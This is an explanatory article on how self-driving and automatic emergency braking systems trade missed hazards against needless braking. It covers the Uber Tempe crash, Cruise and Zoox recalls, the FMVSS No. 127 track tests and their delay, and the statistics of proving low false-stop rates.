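Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required a deceleration above 7 m/s², or a change in deceleration of more than 5 m/s² each second. In an emergency, the software withheld braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The safety driver was supposed to take over during that second. Uber told the NTSB that it feared false alarms would make the car perform extreme manoeuvres for no reason.

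Uber had some grounds for concern about needless braking. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, its self-driving cars were in 37 other crashes and incidents, and another vehicle rear-ended the test car in 25 of them. NTSB doesn't report how many of those followed unnecessary braking. Streetsblog's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018) suggests that comfort was also a motive. It cites a press report in which two anonymous Uber sources claimed that the company had made the braking system less sensitive to unidentified objects. That evidence is weak, and NTSB's timeline attributes the late response mainly to the discarded positions and mistaken classifications.

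When the second was over, the software checked whether it could still avoid the collision within its braking limits. If so, it braked as hard as those limits allowed. If not, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually rather than braking hard to soften the impact.

Together, these rules restricted braking more than a one-second delay suggests. The software began the delay only when the permitted braking was already insufficient, and the car got closer to the hazard during that second. Unless the hazard moved away or the driver acted, the software would almost always calculate at the end of the delay that the crash was unavoidable, so hard braking was least likely in the most urgent situations.

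The recorded speeds imply Herzberg was about 22 metres ahead when the software recognised the emergency. The table shows the estimated speed at which the car would have hit her if it had begun braking then. For simplicity, the estimates assume she would still have been in the way when the car arrived and ignore the gentle slowing already under way.

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | If the brakes respond instantly | If they take 0.2 seconds to respond |
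|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 m/s², rising by 5 m/s² each second (Uber's limits at the time) | 35 mph | 38 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², rising by 20 m/s² each second | 23 mph | 28 mph |
| 9 m/s² (the average Tempe police found the car could achieve there) | Stops just short | 14 mph |

The actual impact speed was 39 mph. Braking immediately within Uber's limits would have made little difference, because the deceleration would have built up too slowly. In fact, if Uber had removed only the one-second delay, the software would not have braked hard. It would have calculated immediately that it couldn't prevent the crash, and sounded its alarm a second earlier. To reduce the impact substantially, Uber would have had to remove the delay, let the braking build up faster and allow the car to brake hard even when it couldn't prevent a crash. An impact at 14 mph has about an eighth of the energy of one at 39 mph,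 and a slower car would also have given Herzberg more time to get clear.

### The factory system that Uber switched off

Volvo had equipped the car with AEB, but the AEB was inactive whenever Uber's system was driving. According to both companies, the Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals. The brakes also had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands from the two systems.

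Volvo later simulated how City Safety would have responded, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. It avoided the collision in 17 variations because the car slowed enough for her to walk out of its path. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph.

The simulated system braked only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. It performed so well because it braked hard immediately, even when braking could only soften the impact.

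The result is favourable to Volvo in several ways. The company ran the simulation itself, assumed ideal sensors and had the pedestrian walk in a straight line at constant speed. The car was travelling at almost 44 mph when the simulated braking began, at the edge of the system's stated range for pedestrians. If the system could cut the car's speed by at most 28 mph, it is hard to see how every remaining impact could be below 10 mph.

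Physical tests still support the main conclusion. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed track with the same car model and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. The NTSB concluded that switching off the factory system without fully replacing it had removed a layer of protection.

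### A driver with no warning

Uber's rules depended on a safety driver who kept her hands close to the wheel and a foot over the brake. But the software did not alert her when it began to suppress braking. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to respond.

The driver's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she spent about a third of the time looking down towards the centre console. She looked down again 6 seconds before the crash and didn't look up until about 1 second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond in time to avoid hitting her. It named the driver's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause.

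NTSB also found that Uber had made such a failure more likely. In autumn 2017 the company had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, which allowed it to run more cars. It had cameras pointed at the drivers but rarely reviewed the video, although checks over less than a year had caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy. NTSB cites research showing that people are poor at monitoring automation, and worse when it rarely fails, so the driver is likely to become a less dependable backup as the software improves. A threshold that holds back braking and relies on the driver to prevent most of the resulting crashes, as in the previous section's calculation, becomes harder to justify over time unless the company measures how its drivers respond.

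### How much of the crash was due to suppression?

The perception failure came first and used the most time. The software took 4.4 seconds after first detecting Herzberg to recognise the emergency. If it had predicted her path 4 seconds before impact, the car could have stopped with a steady deceleration of about 2.6 m/s², which is too gentle for Uber's suppression rule to have applied.

The braking rules could not have caused the crash if the software had recognised Herzberg's path in time, or if the driver had been watching the road. But because of them, the car made almost no automatic response to a late recognition that might otherwise have led to a much slower impact or a narrow escape. NTSB accepted that a brief suppression of braking could be reasonable in an experimental system that is expected to raise false alarms. It criticised Uber for combining this with a rule against braking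 only to soften a crash, without adequate protection elsewhere.

The driver's inattention is also partly connected to the suppression, because Uber relied on her to brake in exactly the cases where its software would not. Other contributing factors in the NTSB's report are Uber's poor safety procedures, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

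Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash. By the time it resumed in December 2018, it had removed the suppression period and allowed hard braking to soften an impact. Braking could also build up four times as fast. The software now kept an object's previous positions when its classification changed, and its predictions could allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. Volvo's AEB stayed on, because Uber had moved its own radars to another frequency and the two companies had agreed which system's braking command would take priority. Each car again had two people on board, and a camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds.

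In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away and began braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact. The company also reported no increase in hard braking for false alarms, but by then it was testing only on a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph. At that speed a car needs less than a third of the distance to stop that it needs at 45 mph, so the software can wait longer before it has to decide. The tests therefore don't show that the suppression had been unnecessary, or how many false stops the same software would have made on the Tempe route.

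### Cruise and Zoox brake too hard

In the years after the Tempe crash, US regulators investigated two companies whose self-driving cars had the opposite problem of braking when they shouldn't. NHTSA opened the first case, on General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, in December 2022. It followed three reports of cars that braked hard as another road user approached quickly from behind and then hit them. All three cars had a safety driver on board. A safety driver can press the brake if the software doesn't, but has almost no chance to cancel a sudden stop before the road user behind reacts.

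NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024), which closed the case, reports 7,632 hard-braking events. That figure includes every stop above certain limits, whether or not it was appropriate, so it is not a count of false positives. NHTSA concluded that Cruise's cars had contributed to 10 crashes, four of which injured a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) covers all 1,194 of the company's cars in the United States and describes three possible causes of the unexpected braking. The software could wrongly predict the path of someone following closely, the sensors could lose precision because that person was so near, or the software could brake for a perceived danger ahead that was unrelated to the follower. Cruise counted eight collisions that might be related. It had already updated the software and recalled the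 cars at NHTSA's request, but disagreed with the agency's conclusion. Cruise claimed that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers do, but the report gives no figures for checking this.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had a similar problem in a smaller fleet. In Las Vegas in April 2024, one of its test cars braked too hard for a cyclist beside it, and a motorcyclist who was accelerating, apparently to overtake, hit the car from behind. Four days later in San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up fast behind another Zoox car and crossed from one side of the car's lane to the other. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked, according to Zoox, and the motorcycle ran into the car.

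The San Francisco crash shows that withholding braking is sometimes safer. Braking helps with a danger ahead but worsens a danger approaching from behind. A rule against braking hard in response to a vehicle behind the car when the path ahead is clear might have prevented that crash. Such a rule would be much narrower than Uber's, which applied to every emergency, including those with a person directly in front of the car.

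In total, Zoox's cars contributed to four collisions, three of which caused an injury, according to NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025). All four involved a vulnerable road user. The company recalled 258 vehicles in March 2025, after updating their software. It told NHTSA that neither problem had recurred since April 2024 and that it didn't consider either a defect, because the crashes were minor and the situations rare.

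These numbers are high relative to the size of the fleets. They amount to 8 crashes per 1,000 vehicles for Cruise and 16 for Zoox, compared with 1 to 3 per 100,000 in the complaint cases involving ordinary cars. But self-driving test cars cover far more distance, mostly in cities, and federal rules required their operators to report crashes, while complaints from private owners are voluntary.

### Does a hit from behind mean phantom braking?

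Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University and former safety adviser at NHTSA, has argued that phantom braking is a widespread fault in self-driving cars. Land Line's *Self-driving vehicles not ready for prime time, study suggests* (2025) describes her study, probably *Identifying Research Gaps through Self-Driving Car Data Analysis*, by Cummings and Bauchwitz. The study examined more than 200 crashes involving Cruise, Waymo and Zoox cars in California between December 2021 and November 2023. In nearly half of them, another vehicle hit the self-driving car from behind, about twice the share among human drivers. The study attributed about half of the crashes to cars detecting objects that were not there, and only 10 percent to cars failing to detect real ones.

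If that is right, these companies had set their cars to make far more false positives than misses, at least among errors that end in a crash. But the data are also biased toward that result because they include test cars with safety drivers, who can prevent many of the crashes that a miss would cause but few of those caused by a sudden stop.

Being hit from behind is also weak evidence that a car braked needlessly. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), the company's own account of its early driving, describes eight such crashes in which its car was travelling straight. In six, the car had stopped for a traffic light or sign, and in the other two it was slowing gradually for traffic or a traffic signal.

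Alam, Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger collection of 970 California reports filed up to March 2026. Rear-end crashes involving a stopped vehicle were the largest group, at 27 percent. They used a language model to extract the details, so some classifications may be wrong. An investigator would need the cars' sensor recordings to establish how many hits from behind followed a false positive.

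Comparing the shares of crashes that are hits from behind can also mislead. If a self-driving car rarely hits anyone else, hits from behind will make up a larger share of its crashes even if they become less frequent. *Rise of the machines*, a study by IIHS researchers, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and years. It counted only crashes serious enough to report to the police, and found that Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer per mile. They hit the vehicle ahead 91 percent less often, and other vehicles hit them from behind 40 percent less often.

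These reductions are enough to produce the pattern Cummings found without any increase in phantom braking. Suppose that human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, and that in 25 of them another vehicle hits the driver's car from behind. Waymo's cars would then have 32 crashes over the same distance, including 15 hits from behind. The share of crashes that were hits from behind would rise from 25 to 47 percent, even though there were fewer of them. Some phantom braking could still be part of the reason these crashes fell less than others, but the reason could also be that the driver behind has more control over them. The IIHS result doesn't apply to Cruise or Zoox, whose recalls are much stronger evidence of unnecessary hard braking.

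Cummings also compared crash rates. According to Land Line, Waymo had about 1,000 crashes per 100 million miles, Cruise up to 3,000 and Zoox up to 4,000, compared with 224 for the average human driver and nearly 1,400 for ride-hailing drivers. Land Line notes that the differences are not statistically significant, and Cummings turned to the causes of the crashes because she didn't consider the rates scientifically valid.

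The reporting rules are another reason to distrust the rates. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, self-driving companies had to report even trivial contact until 2025, while people don't report around half of their crashes. In *Rise of the machines*, only 22 percent of the self-driving crashes were definitely or possibly serious enough for a police report. If the same share applied to Waymo's 1,000, the result would be about 220, almost exactly the human rate. The match is partly coincidence, since the two studies cover different periods and places, but it shows how much the comparison depends on which crashes are counted.

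Counts of rear-end collisions leave out some of the harm a stopped car can cause. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a Waymo that stood on a freeway for more than two minutes while four vehicles drove around it. A fifth driver tried to do the same and hit a pickup truck in the next lane, without either vehicle touching the Waymo. The pickup crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet.

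### Too confident, then too late

In April 2025, less than a month after Zoox's recall for excessive braking, one of its empty robotaxis collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas. Nobody was hurt. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* 25E-029 explains that at speeds above 40 mph the software could make an "inaccurately confident" prediction of what another vehicle would do, and then be unable to avoid it. There is no evidence that the update from the earlier recall caused this error by making the cars less cautious, but the two recalls show that one company's software can both brake unnecessarily and fail to avoid a collision.

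In June 2026, another empty Zoox car drove into smoke at an active fire scene that had no cones around it, then braked hard and tried to steer away, according to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* 26E044. The car had good reason to stop and should have done so before it entered the smoke, but a recording of only the last few seconds might look like phantom braking.

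## What do regulators demand on each error, and what can their tests show?

US regulators deal with the two errors at different stages. Before a car goes on sale, its manufacturer will have to certify that it avoids contact in a long list of track tests, while only two tests check for needless braking. NHTSA handles other false positives after the sale, by investigating complaints and seeking recalls. US law sets no maximum number of needless stops per kilometre.

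### What FMVSS No. 127 requires

The standard applies from 1 September 2029 to new cars and light trucks with a maximum loaded weight of up to 4,536 kg (10,000 pounds). According to the eCFR, AEB must operate at 10 to 145 km/h (90 mph) for a vehicle ahead and at 10 to 73 km/h for a pedestrian. The track tests cover a narrower range of speeds, and a car that touches the target in any of them fails.

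| In the car's path | Speed of the tested car | Lighting |
|---|---|---|
| A stationary car | 10–80 km/h, or 70–100 km/h if the driver brakes too gently | Daylight |
| A car moving at 20 km/h | 40–80 km/h, or 70–100 km/h if the driver brakes too gently | Daylight |
| A car 12–40 m ahead that brakes at 0.3–0.5 g | 50 or 80 km/h | Daylight |
| An adult crossing from the right at 5 km/h | 10–60 km/h | Daylight and darkness |
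| An adult crossing from the left at 8 km/h | 10–60 km/h | Daylight |
| A child emerging from behind parked cars | 10–50 km/h | Daylight |
| An adult standing in the road | 10–55 km/h | Daylight and darkness |
| An adult walking along the road, away from the car | 10–65 km/h | Daylight and darkness |

In the dark tests, the ambient light is at most 0.2 lux, roughly the light of a full moon. The car has to pass with its low beams and again with its high beams. All the tests take place on a dry road with good grip.

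The top speed of 100 km/h (62 mph) is less demanding than it sounds because, above 80 km/h, AEB only has to add to braking that has already begun. A robot presses the brake pedal one second after the car's warning, hard enough for a deceleration of 0.4 g (3.9 m/s²). A driver who is already braking has recognised the danger, so the extra force is unlikely to interrupt a swerve. The conflict with steering is greater between about 50 and 80 km/h, where the car has to stop by itself and must start braking while the driver could still steer clear.

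Between 80 and 145 km/h, AEB must also operate when the driver does nothing, but no test measures how well it does so. Carmakers petitioned for definitions of "operate" and "imminent", but NHTSA (2024) declined to provide them. The agency also removed "imminent" from the no-contact requirement for vehicles, to make clear that the test doesn't assess when braking starts. A manufacturer therefore still seems free to choose late braking that only softens the impact at motorway speeds, where a false stop is most dangerous.

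Manufacturers may not give drivers a switch that turns AEB off, except in police vehicles or when low-range four-wheel drive, tow mode or another vehicle system would interfere with AEB. Carmakers petitioned NHTSA to allow a switch, but it refused. The ban stops annoyed drivers from turning AEB off permanently, but someone whose car brakes needlessly at the same bridge every morning may have to press the accelerator to override it. A car that allows this override can still pass the tests because testers release the accelerator after the warning.

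### A steel plate and two parked cars

For the first false-activation test, testers lay a steel plate on the road, like those road crews use to cover trenches. The plate is 2.4 by 3.7 metres and 25 mm thick. A radar that measures height poorly may mistake it for an obstacle. In the second test, the test car drives between two stationary cars 4.5 metres apart. A car 1.8 metres wide has about 1.35 metres to spare on each side, so the software has to recognise that the obstacles are real but not in the way.

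The car approaches the plate or the parked cars at 80 km/h in daylight, once without manual braking and once with a robot applying the brakes. The robot starts braking 24 metres away, at the same 0.4 g as in the no-contact tests. The automatic system fails if it adds 0.25 g (2.5 m/s²) or more to the deceleration in either run, but a false warning without braking is allowed.

The limit applies to peak deceleration, so a long, gentle slowdown can pass while a short jolt fails. Suppose a car traveling at 80 km/h gives a false warning, then starts braking at 0.24 g when it is 4 seconds from the plate. It will slow to about 31 km/h by the time it reaches the plate and still comply. A car that brakes at 0.5 g for half a second loses only 9 km/h and fails, although the driver behind would have much less trouble with it.

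The test conditions also exclude bridges, overhead signs and gantries above the car's path, which are among the best-documented causes of false AEB braking. The tests therefore could not reveal Nissan's trouble with metal overpasses. Apart from the two parked cars, no vehicle or stationary object may be within 7.4 metres of the car's path, which rules out most guard rails. These exclusions make the tests repeatable, but they remove much of what causes radar errors on real roads.

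Even for steel plates and parked cars, passing the tests is weak evidence of a low false-braking rate. There are two tests, each with two versions, for a total of four runs. A system that braked falsely in half of such encounters would still pass all four about 6 percent of the time, assuming the runs were independent. NHTSA may repeat the tests as often as it likes, but another run over the same plate on the same track adds little evidence.

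In its 2023 proposal, NHTSA described the two tests as a baseline and acknowledged that they could not eliminate false activations. In the final rule, it considered two alternatives, having manufacturers document their development process and requiring data storage, but kept the track tests. Stored data could have been more useful than the track tests for estimating how often cars brake needlessly, if it covered every activation and someone collected it.

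### Would the no-contact rule cause more needless braking?

Carmakers objected strongly to the test in which the vehicle ahead brakes. In the hardest version, both cars travel at 80 km/h, 12 metres apart, and the one in front brakes at 0.5 g. Volkswagen, Porsche and Rivian argued that AEB would have to predict further ahead, with less certainty, and would brake when no collision was going to happen. Some commenters said the car would have to brake immediately at full force, which would endanger the traffic behind. Mobileye added that the test was unrealistic, because 12 metres is a gap of about half a second and research at ten sites had found a median gap of 1.74 seconds.

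A simple calculation suggests that the car doesn't have to brake immediately. If the car in front instantly starts braking at 0.5 g and the one behind can brake at 9 m/s², the rear car avoids contact as long as full braking begins within about 1.5 seconds. The brakes need part of that time to respond, which leaves the software about a second to check whether the front car keeps braking. Even then, the software will sometimes act just before the driver in front releases the pedal.

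NHTSA replied that 12 metres at 80 km/h is already close to an emergency and that even an attentive driver would struggle to react in time. One of six 2023 models it tested avoided contact in all five trials of this kind, and another did so in two. These results support the agency's view that the test is achievable, but the trials did not measure how often the same cars would brake unnecessarily, which is the carmakers' main worry.

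The agency wrote that "false positive activation that causes an unreasonable risk to safety is a defect issue", but it left manufacturers to decide how their systems should tell false positives from real hazards. A manufacturer therefore faces a precise test for misses and only a vague legal limit on needless braking, which gives it a reason to tune its system to pass the test first.

In June 2024 the carmakers' association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, petitioned NHTSA to relax the rule. Toyota and Volkswagen also filed petitions. One request was to allow contact at up to 10 km/h. Braking at 9 m/s², a car needs 43 centimetres to stop from 10 km/h, so a car at 80 km/h could start braking only about two hundredths of a second later. The change would therefore prevent very few needless stops, though it would spare manufacturers many narrow failures in track tests.

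In a second request, which could matter more, the petitioners asked for several attempts at each test, with a pass for avoiding contact in, for example, five of seven runs. A system that avoids contact in 80 percent of runs would pass that test 85 percent of the time. Under the adopted standard, one contact is a failure. Even a system that avoids contact in 99 percent of runs has about a 40 percent chance of at least one contact in 50 runs, so a manufacturer needs a safety margin.

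That margin could cause some extra false positives. The Alliance pointed to NHTSA research in which the TTC at the start of braking varied by at least 0.15 seconds. To cover such variation, a manufacturer might set AEB to brake 0.15 seconds earlier. At 80 km/h, with the braking and steering values used earlier, the period in which AEB brakes while the driver could still swerve would grow from about 0.47 to 0.62 seconds. The number of needless stops this adds depends on how many drivers swerve that late, which neither side measured.

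NHTSA rejected both requests in November 2024. It argued that US law allows it to set standards that force manufacturers to improve their technology, so existing cars don't all have to pass. The car that did best in NHTSA's tests cost less than the market average. The agency also cited IIHS tests at 70 km/h, in which the share of vehicles that avoided the target in every run rose from 10 percent for the 2023 model year to 56 percent for 2024. These tests were slower than the hardest US ones, and the Alliance noted that even NHTSA's best car hit the target in some runs under the most demanding conditions.

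### The UN rules on false reactions

Volkswagen and Porsche wanted the United States to adopt the approach of UN Regulation No. 152, which the European Union, Japan and many other countries apply to cars and vans. According to NHTSA, the regulation requires AEB to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead only up to a speed difference of 40 km/h, and above that to reduce the impact speed. On a dry road, the UN rule thus requires full avoidance only at speeds where AEB doesn't have to brake while the driver could still steer clear, whereas the US rule also requires it at much higher speeds.

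The UN regulation also allows some failures. Testers run each scenario twice and may repeat it once if a run fails, but no more than 10 percent of the runs in a category may fail. Manufacturers may provide an off switch if using it takes at least two deliberate actions and AEB turns back on the next time the car starts.

For false positives, Regulation No. 152 relies mainly on an assessment of the manufacturer's design. The manufacturer must show that the system minimises warnings and avoids braking when no collision is imminent. The regulation lists situations to consider, including a vehicle ahead turning off the road, a bend with a guard rail, and a lane change at roadworks. These are closer to what drivers complain about than the steel plate in the US test. But an assessment of documents and selected tests is harder for an outsider to repeat than the US track test, and neither the US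 nor the UN rules limit the number of false stops per kilometre.

### The lawsuit and the proposed delay

The Alliance's president, John Bozzella, called the 2024 decision disastrous and predicted that it would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers" without really improving safety, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, an article by the law firm Nelson Mullins. NHTSA expected the standard to save 362 lives and prevent or reduce 24,321 injuries a year.

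On 17 January 2025 the Alliance asked the federal appeals court in Washington to review the standard. Three days later, the new Trump administration told agencies to consider postponing rules that had not yet taken effect, and NHTSA (2025) delayed the November amendments until 20 March. In February the court put the case on hold at the government's request. It was still on hold in April 2026, so no court had ruled on whether the no-contact requirement is lawful.

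On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed to move the deadline for major manufacturers from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031, and for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032. The 2029 date stands unless NHTSA adopts the change, although the headline of its announcement uses the word "extends". The proposal would also clarify how far test speeds may vary and add a procedure for checking that AEB detects its own malfunctions.

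NHTSA's stated reasons mostly concern misses. Its administrator said the technology had "not progressed as much as expected", and the agency cited 2025 models' difficulties at high speed and in low light. In the notice, as quoted in Land Line's *NHTSA*, the agency warns that manufacturers might be unable to certify some vehicles, and therefore unable to sell them. Two years earlier, under the previous administration, the agency had described rapid progress and called the 2029 deadline practicable. The newer tests may have revealed a real problem, but without published failure rates, it is hard to judge how far the cars are from compliance.

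In the proposal, regulators also ask for data on false-positive braking and the risks of unexpected braking. The public has 60 days to respond after the notice appears in the Federal Register. Manufacturers with connected cars are best able to provide this data, but they have an interest in the outcome. Their data would therefore be more persuasive if it included the video and speed records behind each classification and the hazards that the same cars missed.

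Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary. The group, an alliance of consumer, health and police organisations and insurers, points out that the rule already gave the industry more than five years to comply and that 90 percent of new cars have some form of AEB. It also finds the delay hard to reconcile with the government's effort to introduce self-driving cars sooner, since they depend on automatic braking. The 90 percent figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because it includes systems that manufacturers built for a voluntary commitment covering only low speeds.

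If the standard saves 362 lives a year once every car on the road meets it, delaying it by two model years would lead to roughly 724 more deaths over the time those cars are in use. The number would be lower if many of those cars met the standard anyway, or if the earlier deadline led to dangerous false braking that two more years of development would have prevented. The carmakers have not shown how large that second effect would be.

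### Heavy trucks still have no federal rule

FMVSS No. 127 doesn't cover heavy trucks. NHTSA and the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates trucking companies, proposed a separate AEB requirement for these trucks in 2023 but haven't adopted it. The government's July 2026 regulatory agenda still listed a revised proposal as forthcoming, according to Safety+Health's *New requirements for automatic braking and electronic logging*.

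Many truckers had responded to an earlier call for comments with accounts of false braking, for example at guard rails on a curve. Lewie Pugh, of the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, told a House committee in 2024 that a tanker full of moving liquid stops very differently from a trailer loaded with paper towels, Land Line reports. The load affects both errors. If a truck travelling at 90 km/h can brake at 6 m/s² with one load but only 4 m/s² with another, it has to start braking 2.1 seconds before impact with the first load and 3.1 seconds before impact with the second. A system with a single fixed setting would brake a second too early with one load or a second too late with the other, so a truck standard would need tests with different loads.

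### Defects and recalls

Manufacturers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA doesn't approve car models before they go on sale, but it can test them later. A manufacturer that learns of a safety defect has to report it, notify owners and repair the vehicles free of charge. If it refuses, NHTSA can order a recall after an investigation.

The law defines a safety problem as an unreasonable risk of crashes, injury or death, but sets no limit on the rate of false braking. In *United States v. General Motors* (1975), a federal appeals court held that the government can prove a defect by showing a significant number of failures, and what counts as significant depends on the circumstances. Past cases therefore provide no clear limit. Hyundai recalled its early-braking cars after 0.9 reports per thousand vehicles, while NHTSA closed its Tesla case without a recall after 1.7 complaints per thousand.

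This system can deal with a model that is clearly worse than others, or with an identifiable fault such as Paccar's misplaced radar. It is poorly suited to a moderate rate of false braking that most cars share, because no model would stand out. It is also slow. The Tesla investigation lasted more than four years, and by the end few owners were still complaining.

Recalls for false braking can also lead to more misses, since the quickest fix is often to make AEB less sensitive. FMVSS No. 127 will limit this once it applies, because US law forbids manufacturers to knowingly disable equipment they installed to meet a safety standard. A software update therefore shouldn't leave AEB unable to avoid contact in the track tests. No such minimum requirement exists before 2029, and the new standard will provide only a partial one above 80 km/h.

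### How much driving proves a low rate?

Regulators test mainly for misses, partly because misses are easier to test. A tester can stage an emergency every few minutes, but a needless stop may occur only once in hundreds of thousands of kilometres of ordinary driving.

Suppose false stops occur at random, at an average rate of *r* per kilometre. The probability of driving *N* kilometres without one is e^(−*rN*), which falls to 5 percent when *rN* is about 3. A test of *N* kilometres without a false stop therefore shows, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is below 3/*N*. If one false stop occurs, the limit rises to about 4.74/*N*.

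| Claim to prove | Distance needed with no false stop | Distance needed with one |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than one per 100,000 km | 300,000 km | 474,000 km |
| Fewer than one per 200,000 km | 600,000 km | 949,000 km |
| Fewer than one per 1,000,000 km | 3,000,000 km | 4,740,000 km |

Ten test cars that each cover 500 km a day need 60 days to drive 300,000 km. A system with a true rate of one false stop per 200,000 km, half the permitted rate in the first row, has only a 22 percent chance of passing the test by completing that distance without one. A 95 percent chance would require a rate of about one in 6 million km. A manufacturer can improve the odds by planning a longer test that allows a few false stops.

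The formula also assumes that the test resembles customers' driving. False stops cluster at particular bridges, bends and railway crossings, so 300,000 km on one motorway mostly shows how the car behaves on that motorway. The evidence applies only to the software tested, and may no longer hold after an update that changes how the system detects objects, predicts paths or decides to brake. A company that released four such updates a year and repeated the whole test each time would have to drive 1.2 million km a year to support the weakest claim in the table.

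### Replaying old drives and running silently

Engineers can avoid much of that driving by running the new software on recorded sensor data and noting every moment at which it would have braked. If the recording shows that the car drove on without braking and nothing was in its way, the braking command was a false positive. If the driver braked or steered, the engineers have to estimate whether there would otherwise have been a collision.

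A replay can't show how other road users would have responded to the braking. It also has limited use for new hardware, because a different camera or radar would have produced different measurements. If engineers use the same recordings to find and correct false stops, replaying them again will make the software look better than it is. They need a separate set of drives that they didn't use for tuning, and they have to replace it once they have used it to choose between versions.

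Silent running, often called shadow mode, compares the new software with the old in customers' cars. The new software receives live sensor data but cannot control the brakes, while the old software continues to protect the driver. A fleet of 100,000 cars that each cover 20,000 km a year would drive 300,000 km in about 80 minutes on average. Data from a single morning could still be misleading, so the manufacturer would have to keep testing through different seasons, weather and traffic.

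The work then shifts from driving to reviewing braking commands. At one false command per 100,000 km, the fleet would produce 20,000 false commands a year. At five minutes each, reviewing them all would take nearly 1,700 hours, about a year's work for one person, and reviewers would also have to check the justified commands to tell them apart from the false ones. Reviewing a random sample would be enough to estimate the rate of false commands.

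Shadow mode can also reveal misses if the car records every crash, not just the moments when the new software would have braked. If 5 in every 1,000 cars hit the vehicle ahead in a year, as assumed earlier, engineers would have about 500 crashes to check across the fleet. The old AEB failed to prevent these crashes, so engineers can use them to find where the new software does better. To find out whether it does worse anywhere, they also have to check the emergencies in which the old system braked successfully.

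NHTSA doesn't require either method for AEB. An outside auditor could make the results more credible by choosing which recordings to replay, checking a sample of the classifications and confirming that the tested software is the version on sale.

### Deciding what rate is acceptable

A test can show that an error rate is below a limit, but the manufacturer chooses that limit under ISO 21448, an international standard on the safety of the intended functionality. This standard covers harm that arises when no part is broken, for example when a working radar misclassifies a bridge as a car. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in electronic systems.

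Under ISO 21448, a company identifies situations in which the system could behave dangerously and looks for others it hasn't thought of. It then sets an acceptance criterion, a level of risk it considers reasonable, and derives a validation target, such as a distance to drive without a false stop. The standard gives no universal number, so a company might compare the risk with that of human drivers or an earlier system.

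The test distance required depends heavily on how hard the car brakes. Suppose a company accepts one rear-end crash caused by false braking per 100 million km. If one false stop in 100 leads to a crash, the company can allow one false stop per million km, and it must drive 3 million km without a false stop to show that it meets this limit. If it limits the force and duration of braking so that only one false stop in 1,000 leads to a crash, it can allow one per 100,000 km and needs only 300,000 km of testing. But the gentler system may also hit more real obstacles, and a system that never braked would meet the false-braking criterion, so the company also needs a criterion for misses.

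Writing down both criteria makes the trade-off visible inside the company, but ISO 21448 doesn't require the company to publish them. A manufacturer can also sell a car in the United States without following the standard.

A railway project has proposed a limit of 0.0001 false emergency brakings per hour, or one every 10,000 hours. For a car that averages 50 km/h, this would be one false stop per 500,000 km, or one every 25 years for someone who drives 20,000 km a year. Proving that a train meets the limit would take 30,000 hours without a false stop. One train running 12 hours a day would need almost seven years, and ten trains would need about eight months.

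Regulators can't simply apply the figure to cars. Signalling keeps trains apart, so a false stop is much less likely to cause a rear-end collision on a railway than on a motorway, though it can throw standing passengers to the floor and block the line. Trains also run on fixed routes, where engineers can record every bridge and signal in advance, while a car has to meet its limit on roads that nobody has tested. A regulator could still set a limit for cars and check it with data from cars already on the road, which can accumulate 30,000 hours of driving far more quickly than ten trains can.
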